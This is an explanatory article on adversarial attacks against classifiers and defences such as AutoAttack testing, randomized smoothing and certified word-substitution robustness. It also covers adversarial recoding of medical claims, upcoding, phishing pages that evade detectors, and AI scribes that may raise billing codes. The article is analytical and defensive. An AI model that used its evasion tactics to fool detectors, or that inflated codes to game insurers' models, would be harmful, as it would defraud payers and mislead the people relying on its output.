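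Croce and Hein found that poor testing by developers could inflate the reported robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks too. One network's reported figure was 66.9%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 26.9%. Another's fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. The figure for Mądry and colleagues' method fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

Even AutoAttack can miss errors when the gradient is misleading. One network on RobustBench keeps only the largest internal values in each layer, which makes its output change abruptly as the image changes. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.4% after thirty further runs of Square Attack and one more of PGD.

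### Guarantees from random noise

A proof avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every change within the budget. The most widely applicable method for images is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It uses voting, like the certificates for rotated images, but the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, although the classifier needs training on noisy images to be accurate.

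Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the final answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the image by 0.3, or 0.6 standard deviations, the converted value of pA can fall at worst to 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. If the attacker moves the image by 0.64, pA can fall to 50% while pB rises to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

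An ℓ2 distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163 brightness levels, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.4 of a level each. If the noise is on every pixel, the guarantee therefore covers less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

To cover noise of 0.02 on every value, R would have to be about 7.8. With the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 6, six times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a mole through that much noise. Making the classifier more certain doesn't help enough either, because the program has to estimate pA from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, pA could still be slightly below 1, so at 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, the largest possible R is about 1.9.

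The main result on ImageNet was a guaranteed correct answer for 49% of images under any change with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.5. This guarantee is valuable because it covers even unknown attacks within that limit. But the limit is much smaller than in the RobustBench tests, where the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of about 6.

A developer can instead train a network whose outputs are easy to bound. RobustBench includes one such network for CIFAR-10, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% under noise of eight levels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which would be too few for most purposes.

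### Guarantees for a list of synonyms

For text, a proof can cover every combination of word replacements from a fixed list. Robin Jia and others developed such a method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). Their program calculates the lowest score that any combination could produce, without trying them one by one.

In the invented clinical note, "lumbago" and "alcohol dependence" give the lowest possible score, −1.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 = −0.4. This is below 0, the threshold for high risk, so a high-risk rating is not guaranteed for every version of the note. If further training raised the weight of "lumbago" to 0.6, the lowest score would be +0.1, and all four versions would be rated high-risk. The same calculation would work for a note with a hundred replaceable words and far too many versions to list.

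For a neural network, the program finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words at each position. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the values at each layer in turn. These bounds become looser from layer to layer, so training has to keep them tight as well as reduce errors. This method never underestimates the maximum error in Mądry and colleagues' formula, whereas PGD may.

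Jia and colleagues' networks correctly classified 75% of full-length film reviews when these were altered by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. An ordinary network classified 8% correctly, and one trained with random word replacements classified 35% correctly.

Useful bounds are hard to obtain this way for large models such as BERT. *SAFER* (Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu, 2020) avoids the problem by adapting randomized smoothing to words. It classifies many copies of the text, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and takes the most common answer, so it needs only the classifier's outputs.

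An attacker who replaces a word also changes the list from which the program draws its random synonyms. Suppose the old and new lists always overlap by 90%. After two replacements, the random versions are still the same with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so no answer's share of the votes can change by more than 19 percentage points. If the top answer had 90% of the votes and the only other answer had 10%, the worst case is 71% against 29%, and the top answer still wins. After five replacements, the limit is 41 points and the worst case is 49% against 51%, so it is no longer guaranteed to win.

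Neither method proves anything about words outside its list. Suppose "backache" is missing from the list and adds only 0.2 to the score. The note with "backache" and "alcohol dependence" then scores −0.3 and counts as low-risk, even though the proof for the listed words is correct. The proof also doesn't cover misspellings such as "alcohol abse" or rewordings of the whole sentence.

A longer list of synonyms isn't always better. If it includes "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" as synonyms, a classifier that meets the guarantee has to ignore a difference that may matter medically. Whoever writes the list therefore has to decide which terms mean the same thing before the guarantee can be proved.

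Where no good list exists, a developer can try to reduce the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words, as Ming and colleagues did with medical articles. Part of their method is called domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier, the "adversary", learns to predict an article's subject from the main model's internal representation. Despite its name, this training doesn't use attacks, and it gives no guarantee against them.

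### Rules and access limits for records

A program can help defend tables and lists of codes by rejecting impossible records, which takes little computation and isn't an option for images. The FraudBench results on loans show that many damaging changes break no rule, so this check misses them.

An organisation can also limit who can change each field. If a laboratory's computer sends results straight to the hospital's database and doctors can't edit them, a doctor who wants a different prediction has to change something else. As with the frozen columns in FraudBench, this helps only if the classifier relies on the protected fields.

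Whether a defence holds can also depend on the direction in which an attacker can change the data. Suppose a clinic can add diagnosis codes to a claim but can't remove those a hospital has already recorded. If no code has a negative weight in a fraud score, the clinic can never lower the score by adding codes. The score may be less accurate, though, because some codes do make fraud less likely.

Adversarial training was the best of the three defences in FraudBench on the datasets with rules. It works for tables if the attack used in training obeys the same rules as a real attacker. Otherwise the classifier is trained on rows that could never occur. For tabular foundation models, Djilani and colleagues found that putting adversarial rows among the labelled ones worked better than adjusting the parameters, which did little. They trained with a smaller perturbation limit (0.3) than the attacker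 had in the test (0.5), so the gain didn't depend on matching the attacker's limit exactly.

Randomized smoothing looks more promising for tables than for images because a table record has fewer values. An R of 0.64 allows a change of 0.12 in all 28 columns of the loan data at once, compared with 0.0017 in every value of the image. But random noise doesn't suit categories, and a classifier that is right on only about two-thirds of loans may rarely have enough confidence in its predictions to give a large R.

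With diagnosis codes, a program could sometimes prove a prediction robust by testing every version of a record with one or two codes swapped, instead of calculating bounds. If none of these versions changes the prediction, the proof covers up to two swaps from the chosen list of substitutes. Five swaps allow far too many versions to test.

### Defending against several kinds of change

A defence against one kind of change can leave a classifier more vulnerable to another. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved this for some simple tasks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). The task with one strong value and 10,000 faint ones shows why.

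An attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 defeats a classifier that averages the faint values, so the best choice against this attacker is to use only the strong value. But an attacker who may change a single value by 2 can turn the strong value from +1 to −1, which makes that classifier always wrong. Averaging the faint values works better against this second attacker, because changing one of them by 2 moves the average by only 2/10,000, or 0.0002.

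Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on several attacks at once, using either all of them on each image or only the one that caused the largest error. On digits and CIFAR-10, none of these networks was as robust as networks trained against one attack alone. On digits, training against three kinds of noise gave only about 50% accuracy, partly because the networks had learned to mask their gradients. Each added attack also slows training.

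Later work shows that the trade-off isn't equally severe for all designs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against ℓ∞ noise. Many recent networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Replacing this step with a few layers of small overlapping filters made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ noise, and improved their robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise even more, although they had never trained on either. (The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.)

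These are all kinds of pixel noise, and protection carries over less well to other changes. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, training against noise barely helped with rotation, and worst-of-10 training worked much better. Zimmerli found that further training on adversarial images helped a standard network cope with changes to an image's structure, but not with changes to its colours. A clinic that photographs moles under different lamps would therefore need to test colour changes separately, even if its classifier withstood noise and rotation.

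## Has anyone used such changes outside the laboratory?

Doctors and billing staff have long chosen codes with the insurer's decision in mind, but there seems to be no published case of anyone in health care computing an adversarial perturbation against a classifier in use. The recoded claim in the *Science* figure falls somewhere between choosing codes in this way and computing a perturbation.

### Where the recoded claim comes from

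In the figure, the insurer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome alongside heart disease and obesity, but approves a second version that replaces the syndrome with high blood pressure and two disorders of blood fats. Metabolic syndrome means having several risk factors together, such as obesity, high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and poor control of blood sugar. The second claim therefore mostly lists separately the conditions that the first one groups under a single name.

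Finlayson and colleagues took the example from the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists. They report that the society's website advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and recommended billing for the specific diseases instead. They cite a 2005 article in the journal *Diabetes Care* for this, not the web page, so the advice may have been about fourteen years old when *Science* published their paper.

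"Denied" and "approved" in the figure are the outcomes one would expect from the advice, not the results of a test on an insurer's model. The denial might not involve a classifier, since a fixed list of combinations that the insurer refuses would have the same effect.

The article also gives the syndrome's code as 277.77 in the text but 277.7 in the figure, a slip that doesn't affect the argument. The figure is correct. According to *Incidence and Prevalence of the Metabolic Syndrome* (2018), a US military health study, the code 277.7 was approved in 2001 under the name "dysmetabolic syndrome X".

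Older sources suggest insurers didn't all behave as the advice implies. Endocrinology Coding Alert's *Report Metabolic Syndrome, But With Caution* (2004) quotes a coder in Georgia who reported 277.7 about 25 times a month. She said insurers had been slow to accept the code at first but now paid without trouble. This is one person's experience, but as published evidence it is about as direct as the advice.

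Doctors also had medical reasons to leave out metabolic syndrome. In 2005, the American and European diabetes associations called the syndrome ill defined and said doctors should not diagnose it, according to California Healthline's *ADA, European Association Challenge Diagnosis of Metabolic Syndrome*. A doctor who listed only the separate conditions might simply have agreed with them.

### False codes and a selection of true ones

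Finlayson and colleagues contrast the recoded claim with upcoding, which is billing for a costlier service or a more serious condition than the facts support. One of their examples is doctors exaggerating how long a patient was under anaesthetic. The recoded claim, as they describe it, leaves out something true but states nothing false.

They call this a "moral gray zone". The advice could help patients get their treatment covered and doctors get paid, but a provider could use the same approach to get the same result as upcoding "without ever committing overt fraud".

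In the United States, the False Claims Act makes providers liable for knowingly submitting false claims to government programmes such as Medicare, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim describing a service can be a misleading half-truth, and therefore false, if it doesn't disclose that the provider broke a requirement that would matter to the payer's decision. The clinic had allegedly billed for therapy under the usual codes without disclosing that some of its staff were unqualified.

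So a list of true codes isn't automatically lawful. The recoded claim probably doesn't mislead anyone in this way, because an insurer can recognise the syndrome from its parts. A claim that left out a fact the insurer couldn't work out would be harder to defend.

The same distinction applies to images and notes. Finlayson and colleagues regard adding computed noise to a photograph as overt fraud, and no honest use of a camera would produce that noise. A rotated photograph is less clear-cut, since a dermatologist could have held the camera at that angle. But suppose a dermatologist takes twenty genuine photographs of a mole, runs them all through the classifier, and submits only the one classified as malignant. The dermatologist has then withheld nineteen results that the insurer would want to know about.

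The article's example for text is a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs the opioid OxyContin and expects an insurer's risk model to block the prescription. The doctor types in specific phrases, or codes that a program has selected, to get it approved. Whether this is dishonest depends partly on the phrases. "Lumbago" is true of a patient with lower back pain, but if the patient has only ever met the criteria for alcohol abuse, "alcohol dependence" is false even if the doctor means well. The patient could also be harmed if the model was right about the risk.

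### Is it an attack if nobody computes anything?

Finlayson and colleagues write in their 2018 preprint that upcoding "can itself be arguably considered a form of adversarial attack against reimbursement algorithms". The usual definition of an adversarial attack lends this some support, since it doesn't require gradients or computers.

A billing office can also search without computing anything, because it sees which claims the insurer pays or denies, much as the spammer in Lowd and Meek's study saw which test messages got through. Over thousands of claims, its staff learn which combinations of codes lead to denials, and they share this with colleagues through newsletters and professional societies. On this view, the Endocrine Society's advice came from a slow black-box attack carried out by hand.

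The main objection to counting upcoding as an adversarial perturbation is that an upcoded claim deceives people just as well as it deceives programs. If a clinic bills a ten-minute visit as a forty-minute one, a human reviewer who sees only the claim will pay it too. The classifier has read the claim correctly, but the claim is false. By contrast, a person who looks at a photo of a benign mole altered with pixel noise would still see a benign mole.

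It is also unclear whether the recoded claim produces a wrong answer. If the patient's contract covers treatment for high blood pressure, the insurer's mistake was denying the first version. If the recoded claim counted as an attack, a well-written appeal against a wrong decision would count as one too.

The choice of term matters because it affects which remedy people consider. Adversarial training might help if a model gives different outputs for equivalent codes, but it does not address a claim for a visit that never took place. An auditor can find such a claim by checking it against the appointment book.

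The *Science* article describes billing tactics as "less formalized adversarial practice" and treats computed attacks as more advanced. That seems reasonable, although what the search responded to is perhaps more important than whether a computer did it. If staff found by trial and error that a model approved payment for a combination of codes the contract plainly excluded, and rearranged true codes to exploit this, they would have made an adversarial example without any mathematics. Showing that this had happened would require both versions of the claim, the model's output for each, and a ruling on what the insurer owed.

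### What known attackers do

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that "cutting-edge" adversarial attacks had not yet been found in health care. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, added that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact "in the wild" more generally.

The most detailed evidence since then comes from computer security. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and staff from companies including Meta and Norton, argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, such as guessing or following a rule of thumb.

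One of their cases is spam on Facebook. An attacker might try to post a pornographic image with text that tempts people to click on a link. Research papers often assume that a single classifier examines such a post and immediately gives a yes-or-no answer, which the attacker can use to improve the next attempt. In systems like Facebook's, the classifier is one component among many, and ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the system has acted on their post. This makes an attack that needs thousands of clear answers very hard to run.

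Another case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which compares the appearance of a web page with that of well-known brands. It missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month. Two researchers examined 100 pages that had got past it in July 2022 and tried to infer how each had done so. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts, which add up to more than 100 because some pages used several tactics:

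| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Anyone could make most of these changes with basic image software. The two papers describe the same pages differently, though Giovanni Apruzzese is an author of both. The 2022 paper presents the case as showing a lack of evidence for adversarial examples, while the 2024 paper calls the pages "adversarial" and says real attackers seem to be turning to adversarial techniques.

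The disagreement is largely about intent. A blurry logo that defeats the detector is an adversarial perturbation if somebody blurred it for that purpose, but a careless criminal might have copied a low-quality image. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that only the attackers could settle this. They also had no access to the detector, so they couldn't check whether the blur made it fail.

In two studies with 235 participants each, people judged whether screenshots of web pages were genuine. They recognised phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so evading the detector seems to have made the pages less convincing. Some changes made in the laboratory did not make pages less convincing. Small images at the bottom of a page, for example, were easy to overlook, especially if people would have had to scroll down to see them, whereas spelling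 mistakes stood out. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people usually are.

Researchers have also defeated the phishing filters of Google and Bitdefender. Commercial products can therefore be vulnerable, but this isn't evidence that criminals attack them this way.

More recent sources add little evidence of real-world use. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews real-world attacks "or limited evidence thereof". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not a second, independent search. Phishing gangs also have cruder options. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026)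 describes a tool for exposing campaigns that avoid detection by hiding their content. Attackers who do this don't need to find a subtle change that the detector will misread.

### Why simpler methods usually win

Cost is the most likely explanation for the rarity of these attacks outside the laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them, not computing an adversarial example. He also asks why his company should prioritise this threat when so many more common attacks already get through.

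Schneier (2023) makes a similar point in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* by comparing machine learning with encryption. Attackers rarely break a cipher mathematically, because it is easier to exploit a flaw in the software around it. Likewise, someone can steal a model by querying it thousands of times and reconstructing it, but breaking into the computer that stores it may be easier.

People have profited from medical fraud without tampering with classifiers. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They expect fraud to become more sophisticated only as insurers block the easier methods. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm that a mole was dangerous before paying for its removal, a dishonest clinic would probably start by submitting pictures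 of someone else's melanoma. The clinic would have little reason to add invisible noise until the insurer began checking that the pictures came from the right patient.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence for images than for phishing. People who receive phishing pages report them, so security companies can collect the ones their detectors missed. A medical image with faint noise looks normal, and investigators may have nothing to compare it with unless somebody stored a hash when the camera took it. Companies that discover an attack may also prefer not to publish it.

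Researchers have also studied some kinds of systems and data more than others. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks or defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on images, 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used standard benchmark data. Billing systems, which often use decision trees and confidential records, are very different from what most of these papers studied.

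### Who gains from which codes

Under the fee-for-service system common in the United States, an insurer pays for each service, so providers gain from billing for more services or costlier ones. Insurers usually gain from paying less, so they have a reason to tamper with data too. The preprint describes a hypothetical insurer that adds noise to retinal photographs showing mild disease, so that a classifier reports fewer cases and the insurer pays for fewer operations.

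In Medicare Advantage, insurers have the opposite incentive. The government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for members with more serious diagnoses, so an insurer gains when its members look sicker on paper. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate from MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. The association has an interest in publicizing this figure because it represents hospitals, which insurers also accuse of upcoding.

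In 2023, Cigna agreed to pay about $172 million to settle Justice Department allegations about diagnosis codes in its Medicare Advantage plans, with no finding of liability. One allegation was that Cigna used reviews of patients' charts to add codes that brought in more money, but not to withdraw codes that the charts didn't support. That is also a kind of selection, but it left false codes in place. The government objected to unsupported diagnoses, and none of its allegations required an attack on a classifier.

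### Software that writes notes and selects codes

More doctors are using AI scribes, which could change billing on a large scale. These programs listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and some also suggest codes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a report from the US Congress's audit office, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

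Records seem to contain more diagnoses after clinics adopt such tools. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians using a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more diagnoses that affect payments for sicker patients. At Texas Oncology, the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the more complex levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant thinks fuller documentation is the likely reason. Scribes can't account for the whole rise, because the period begins before they were common. The American Hospital Association points out that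 changes to the coding guidelines also led to more codes for serious conditions.

Insurers are more suspicious of similar trends. An analysis of Blue Cross Blue Shield claims, covering plans with about 62 million members, linked AI coding tools to about $663 million in extra inpatient spending over three years, according to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*. It linked at least another $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. One dispute concerns women diagnosed with anaemia after childbirth who did not receive a transfusion. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, quotes the reply that doctors often treat such anaemia with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false.

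Some insurers have responded by cutting payments automatically. Digital Health Insights reports that on 1 October 2025 Cigna began lowering many claims for mid- and high-level consultations by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code. A fixed rule can do this without machine learning. Such cuts give clinics another reason to buy software that writes more thorough notes, and researchers writing in *npj Digital Medicine* call the result a "coding arms race".

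### Telling the practices apart

The billing evidence is hard to interpret because three quite different practices can produce the same rise in codes:

| Practice | Are the codes true? | What guides the choice of codes | Published evidence in health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complete coding | Yes | The patient's condition and the coding rules | Plausible in many clinics that use AI scribes |
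| Upcoding | No | The payment each code brings | Extensive, from audits and legal cases |
| Optimisation against a model | Either | The model's answers or gradients | No known case |

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a month, and the number billed at a high level rises from 400 to 500 after it installs scribe software. All 100 extra codes could be right if its doctors used to leave out conditions they had treated, or wrong if the software exaggerates. The billing totals would be the same in either case, so someone has to read the charts to find out whether the extra codes are right.

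Even the charts may not show whether a code was justified. When one program writes the note and suggests the code, an exaggeration in the note will appear to support the code. A reviewer would then need a recording of the visit or the doctor's recollection. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* says that most scribes have safeguards against upcoding and that clinicians still have to check the notes, but checking works only if clinicians do it carefully.

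Whether any of this software optimises against insurers' models depends on how its developers built it. One expert told TechTarget that the tools are better at following the coding rules and could be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on "how they're tuned". Developers who tune a program to match expert coders' decisions are aiming for accuracy, but a program tuned on which claims insurers had paid or denied could learn to exploit quirks in their models, even if its developers never intended that. Vendors do have a commercial incentive to increase revenue. HLTH (2026) reports that one vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, and that some products search the whole chart for further diagnoses to bill. But recovered revenue can come from true diagnoses that doctors forgot to list, so the advertisement isn't evidence of optimisation against insurers'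 models.

An investigator could look for codes that shift soon after an insurer changes its model, while the patients, treatments and coding rules stay the same. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Such a shift would be strong evidence that someone was responding to the model, although billing staff who read denial letters and adjusted the codes by hand could also produce it.
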